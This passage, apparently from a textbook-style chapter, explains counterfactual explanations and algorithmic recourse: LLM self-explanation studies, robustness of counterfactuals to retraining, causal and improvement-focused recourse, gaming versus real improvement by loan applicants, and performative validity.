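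The high flip rates do not show that these models could locate their decision boundaries. A review has obvious words to reverse, such as "dull", but nothing in a description of a house shows where a model will put the $1.5 million line. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the text changed, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. With the basic prompt, the largest Qwen model had a flip rate of 94% on film reviews, and its edits changed about 22% of the text.

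The share of edits that fell within passages people had marked as reasons for the label rose with model size, from roughly 30% for the smallest models to between 50% and 60% for the largest. This share measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because a model that relied on a shortcut could score better by editing the passages people expect.

One prompt made the model list the words behind its answer before editing them. The edits became smaller and matched the human reasons more often. Kalyvas and colleagues write that flip rates fell, but the average over all models and both tasks rose slightly, from 62% with the basic prompt to 63% with the word list. It was 65% when the model made its edit in the same conversation as its first answer. The rate did fall for some models, including the largest Qwen model, which went from 94% to 83% on film reviews.

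Both studies used older models, and newer ones may predict their own answers better. Self-explanations can also be useful without containing a valid counterfactual. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that the explanations helped both people and language models predict how a model would answer altered questions. Readers became less likely to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, especially when that answer was wrong. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

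## Whether a counterfactual stays valid when acted on

If a lender's model would have granted a loan at an income of £45,000, saying so stays true even after the lender replaces the model. But an applicant who spends a year raising her income needs the lender to accept her when she returns, and several things can prevent that:

- The lender may have retrained the model, so that the decision boundary has moved.
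- The lender may use another model that is just as accurate overall but disagrees about her.
- She may have followed the advice only roughly, for example by reaching £44,800.
- Other features may have changed meanwhile, such as her savings or her time in her current job.

### How often retraining breaks a counterfactual

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, 2021) tested how retraining affects counterfactuals on six datasets. For each dataset, they trained a network, generated counterfactuals for it, and trained 100 more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In a second experiment, they kept the starting weights and left one record out of the training data each time.

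The table shows how often the networks with new starting weights rejected the counterfactuals on three credit datasets, and how far the counterfactuals were from the original records.

| Method | German credit: failed | Distance | HELOC: failed | Distance | Taiwanese credit: failed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest straight-line distance | 56% | 4.49 | 61% | 0.11 | 72% | 2.65 |
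| PGD with a rising budget | 61% | 1.02 | 11% | 0.32 | 24% | 0.75 |
| PGD, then Stable Neighbor Search | 12% | 3.03 | 0% | 1.79 | 11% | 2.78 |
| Search with a generative model | 35% | 7.15 | 15% | 1.35 | 20% | 4.24 |

Retraining without one training record invalidated 55% of the smallest-distance counterfactuals on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans. The highest failure rate was 94%, for PGD on a medical dataset about seizures. Stable Neighbor Search, the paper's own method, prevented most failures, but its counterfactuals were three to six times as far from the original inputs as those from PGD alone.

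These networks were as similar as separately trained networks can reasonably be. A lender that retrains on a new year of applications changes much more, so a real applicant's counterfactual could still become invalid, despite the 0% on HELOC.

### Robustness to model change

Write θ for the model's parameters and h_θ for the label it gives. A counterfactual x′ is robust to model changes of size ρ if

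h_θ′(x′) = h_θ(x′) for every θ′ with ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ

*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) calls this Δ-robustness. It resembles the norm-ball condition for adversarial examples, except that the ball contains models instead of inputs.

The earlier linear lender scores applicants by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and approves those who score above 0. For an applicant whose two features are both 0, one search suggested the change (0.63, 0.85), which gives her a score of 0.29. If retraining can shift each of the three parameters (3, 4 and −5) by up to 0.1, her score drops by at most 0.1 × (0.63 + 0.85 + 1), or about 0.25, and she still gets the loan. If the parameters can shift by up to 0.2, her score can drop by about 0.50, and the lender may refuse her.

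Robustness adds little distance in this example. The boundary is at a distance of 1, and the closest counterfactuals that stay valid under shifts of 0.1 and 0.5 are at about 1.05 and 1.28.

However, the distance between parameters is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. Doubling all three parameters moves the last one from −5 to −10 but doesn't change any decisions.

### Ways to secure robustness

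The simplest method is to require a score well above the threshold. This works for a linear model, which has only one boundary. In a deep network, moving away from the nearest boundary can bring the record closer to another one. Black and colleagues prove this for a network with a single hidden layer. In their experiments, a counterfactual's distance from the original record explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates, and about 5% or less on most datasets.

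A counterfactual with a high score may still become invalid after retraining if the score drops steeply nearby. Stable Neighbor Search therefore looks near an existing counterfactual for a point where the score is high and changes slowly. It chooses the point that maximises the average score along a straight line from an all-zero record to the candidate. The supporting theorem covers only retraining of the network's last layer and does not bound the failure rate, so the evidence for the method is its experimental results.

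A second approach prepares for the worst model in the ball:

minimise over x′:  d(x, x′) + λ · max over ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ of loss(f_θ′(x′), desired output)

The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Upadhyay and colleagues for finding counterfactuals that stay valid when a model's parameters change. The method repeatedly finds the parameter change that raises the loss most and adjusts the counterfactual to withstand it. For a neural network, they apply the method to a linear approximation, so the result may not hold for the network itself. Other researchers change how the classifier is trained, for example by training it together with a second network that generates robust counterfactuals for it.

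A solver can prove that a counterfactual stays valid for every model in the ball. The interval method replaces each parameter with a range, such as 2.9 to 3.1 for a weight of 3, and calculates the range of scores the counterfactual could receive. If even the lowest score is on the accepted side, every model in the ball accepts the counterfactual. The calculated range may be wider than the true one, so the method may fail to certify a robust counterfactual, but it never certifies a fragile one.

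Probabilistic guarantees are weaker because they allow some chance that a counterfactual becomes invalid. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) requires the counterfactual to keep its label with at least a chosen probability when the model changes in ways the user specifies, such as a new random seed or different training data. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) allows parameter changes of any size, provided that predictions on realistic inputs change little. This avoids the problem with doubled parameters. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Xu and Wu, 2024) extends the guarantee to a wider class of changes. All these probabilities depend on the assumed changes, and a lender that retrains after a recession may change its model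 in ways the assumptions don't cover.

Robust advice also describes the present model less exactly. If £45,000 would have been enough, telling the applicant to aim for £50,000 may protect her, but it overstates what the lender required. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) notes that some users want explanations to respond to small changes, for example in research on how temperature affects sea turtles. A lender could give both figures and explain what each is for.

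### Conflicting models, rough compliance and side effects

Suppose one model accepts applicants who earn at least £45,000, and an equally accurate one accepts those who earn at least £40,000 and owe less than £5,000. An applicant who owes £8,000 and follows the advice to earn £45,000 satisfies only the first model unless she also reduces her debt below £5,000. The tester can't rely on parameter distance to compare the models, because one may be a decision tree and the other a neural network, and so has to run the counterfactual through each candidate model. Jiang and colleagues point out in the survey that when several models vote on a decision, a counterfactual that changes the outcome may still fail on some of them.

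An applicant may follow a counterfactual x′ only approximately, so every record within ε of x′ should get the same label as x′. This is the usual robustness condition with the counterfactual in place of the original input, so methods for certifying classifiers apply. In the linear example, the score changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, so if the counterfactual's score is 0.29, the applicant can miss it by about 0.06 and still get the same label. She has to move 1.06 to reach it, so she can miss by only about 5% of that distance.

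A ball treats overshooting and falling short alike. Overshooting can fail, as with the earlier lender whose model accepts an income of £31,000 but rejects one of £32,000, although most lenders would accept a higher income than they asked for.

Side effects can cancel the benefit of a change even when the applicant makes it exactly as recommended. Suppose the first feature in the linear example is income and the second is time in the current job. Raising income alone by 1.7 would be enough for approval. But if she gets the raise by moving to a new employer and her time in the job falls by 0.2, her score is −5 + 5.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, and the lender refuses her again. Causal recourse, a method by Karimi and colleagues, uses a model of how features affect one another to predict such effects before it recommends an action. Changes unrelated to the action need a separate forecast.

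A lender could also promise to honour its advice until a set date, whatever model it uses by then. That protects the applicant if the model is retrained. But if following the advice makes her no more likely to repay, the lender has committed itself to a wrong decision.

### Gaming and improvement

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes two results of acting on advice. Improvement means the true outcome becomes favourable, so a loan applicant would now repay. Gaming means the model accepts her without any improvement. Freiesleben's applicant who invents two pets is gaming the model if she would still default, though an applicant can also game it without lying.

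This example shows how honest advice can lead to gaming. Its probabilities come from the 2022 paper, which uses them for a hospital that screens visitors for Covid. Half of loan applicants have a steady job. Of those with a job, 91% would repay, compared with 9% of those without one. A healthy bank balance is a sign that an applicant would repay, since 95% of those who would repay have one and only 5% of those who would not. The chance of repayment for each kind of applicant is then as follows.

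| | Healthy balance | Low balance |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 99.5% | 35% |
| No job | 65% | 0.5% |

A lender that requires a predicted chance of repayment of at least 50% accepts everyone with a healthy balance and nobody else. If an applicant with no job and a low balance borrows from a friend for a week to top up her account, her predicted chance rises to 65% and the lender accepts her. Her real chance is still 0.5%, because in this example the balance reflects whether people will repay but doesn't affect it.

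If finding a job affects her as it affects others, her chance of repaying rises to 91%, and her balance will probably become healthy as a result. The model would then accept her with a probability of 87% (0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.05). But an ordinary counterfactual search would never suggest only finding a job, because it holds the balance fixed and the model refuses people who have a job and a low balance.

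### Advice that aims at the outcome

Improvement-focused recourse looks for the cheapest action a that makes the true outcome likely enough:

minimise over a:  cost(a, x)  subject to  P(favourable outcome after a, given x) ≥ γ

Here γ is a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The method is limited to causes of the outcome, so in the example it can recommend the job but not the loan from a friend.

Improvement also makes acceptance likely, provided that the model's scores are accurate for people who have acted. Their average score is then at least γ. People the model accepts score at most 1, and those it refuses score at most the threshold t. If a share η gets accepted, γ can therefore be no larger than η + (1 − η)t, which gives

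η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% get accepted.

König and colleagues compared improvement-focused recourse with ordinary counterfactuals on four simulated datasets, where they knew the true outcomes. The table gives their results for γ = 0.95, using the version of the method that tailors its predictions to the individual. "Other models" are refits on the same data with similar accuracy. Each pair of figures gives the ordinary counterfactual first.

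| Dataset | Outcome became favourable | Accepted by other models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature is a cause | 41% / 95% | 60% / 99% | 3.08 / 4.08 |
| One feature is an effect | 17% / 96% | 67% / 98% | 2.28 / 3.32 |
| Programming skill | 0% / 98% | 76% / 98% | 1.34 / 11.23 |
| Covid screening | 0% / 95% | 100% / 95% | 0.60 / 1.97 |

The difference in outcomes is large and consistent. Other models accepted between 60% and 100% of ordinary counterfactuals, so the evidence on conflicting models is weaker than the paper's statement that they are "unlikely" to accept them. For Covid screening, treating the symptoms worked with every refitted model but did not make anyone healthier.

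The method needs causal knowledge that lenders rarely have. The individual version requires equations for how each feature arises. A less precise version, which predicts the average effect in a group of similar people, needs only a diagram of causes and effects, but it assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the variables. The method also cannot help some people. In the example, an applicant with a job and a low balance has a 35% chance of repaying, but having a job is the only cause of repayment, so the method has no further change to recommend.

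### When many people follow the advice

Following the advice can also change the model so that the advice no longer works. Suppose everyone the lender refused tops up their balance and reapplies, and these applicants make up half of the next model's training data. Among people with no job and a healthy balance, the share who repay falls from 65% to about 5%, so the new model refuses them. That share would fall below one half even if the returning applicants made up only a little over 2% of the data. Under the new model, topping up would work only for the 13% of refused applicants who already had a job.

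*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) calls advice performatively valid if the best possible refitted model still accepts every record that the old model accepted, whatever share of the new data comes from people who acted on the advice. The paper proves that, without hidden common causes, advice can fail to be performatively valid only if it tells people to change an effect of the outcome, such as the bank balance, or if such an effect influenced who was refused and what they were told to do.

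The second problem can arise even when people act only on causes. In the paper's example, an employer predicts which applicants are qualified based on whether they have a degree and are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Half the applicants have a degree. All of these are active on GitHub, and 55% are qualified. Among applicants without a degree, 45% are qualified; the qualified ones are active on GitHub and the rest are not. The employer rejects only applicants who have no degree and are not active on GitHub.

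Suppose the people the model refused all get degrees. Independence also matters for qualification, and these people have less of it than average, so only 18% of them become qualified. Their recorded features now match those of other graduates. If they supply a fifth of the new data, the qualified share among people with degrees falls to 43%, and the new model rejects everyone with a degree, including those who already had one. Advice based on the average effect of a degree could have recommended getting one, but improvement-focused recourse with a high γ would not have, because an individual estimate would have shown that a degree gave these people only an 18% chance of becoming qualified.

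This cannot happen when the advice acts only on causes and either of two assumptions holds. The first is that the hidden influences are drawn afresh after the action, as with a patient's mood on the day of an examination. The second is that they stay the same and the old and new records reveal equally much about them, as they do when relationships are linear with added noise.

In tests on five kinds of simulated data and one dataset of college grades, refitting the model did not change the acceptance rate for improvement-focused recourse. For ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse, the rate fell sharply, by nearly 80% on the college data. However, the researchers designed the tests so that changing an effect was always easier than changing a cause. The results therefore show how badly advice to change an effect can fail, but they do not measure how often real counterfactuals give that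 advice.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, change the model as well as the advice. Their program predicts how applicants will respond to a model, retrains the model on the predicted data and repeats until the model stops changing. The final model is stable because applicants' responses to it give the lender no reason to replace it. The advice is still chosen to give applicants the highest score for the least effort, so only the model can protect against gaming, and it should do so by giving less weight to features that people can change without improving.

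The stable models predicted better than a model trained without regard to people's responses, and the advantage grew as people responded more strongly. But on partly simulated loan data, full retraining never stabilized when responses were strong. The method covers only linear models with known causes. In its test on Taiwanese credit records, the outcome was a score calculated from the features, not actual repayment.

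### The applicant's interest in approval

An applicant may reasonably object that she only wants the loan and did not ask how to improve herself. In the programming example, adding activity to a GitHub profile took far less effort than earning a degree, and it was enough to pass the employer's current model every time. If an applicant can reapply before the next refit, and few others game the model in the same way, the easier change may well work. König and colleagues accept that gaming can be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose.

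The objection is strongest for people the model refused by mistake. An applicant who would have repaid anyway gains nothing from becoming more creditworthy, and any honest way of getting approved corrects the lender's error. The objection is weaker for someone who would default, since approval may leave her with a debt she can't pay, but usually nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

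If a lender withheld ordinary counterfactuals, it would also hide whether its model relies on features that an applicant could contest but not change, such as her country of origin. König and colleagues therefore suggest also giving a varied set of explanations to people who want to contest a decision. A lender that does so should tell the applicant which changes would have reversed the old decision and which it expects to count when she reapplies.
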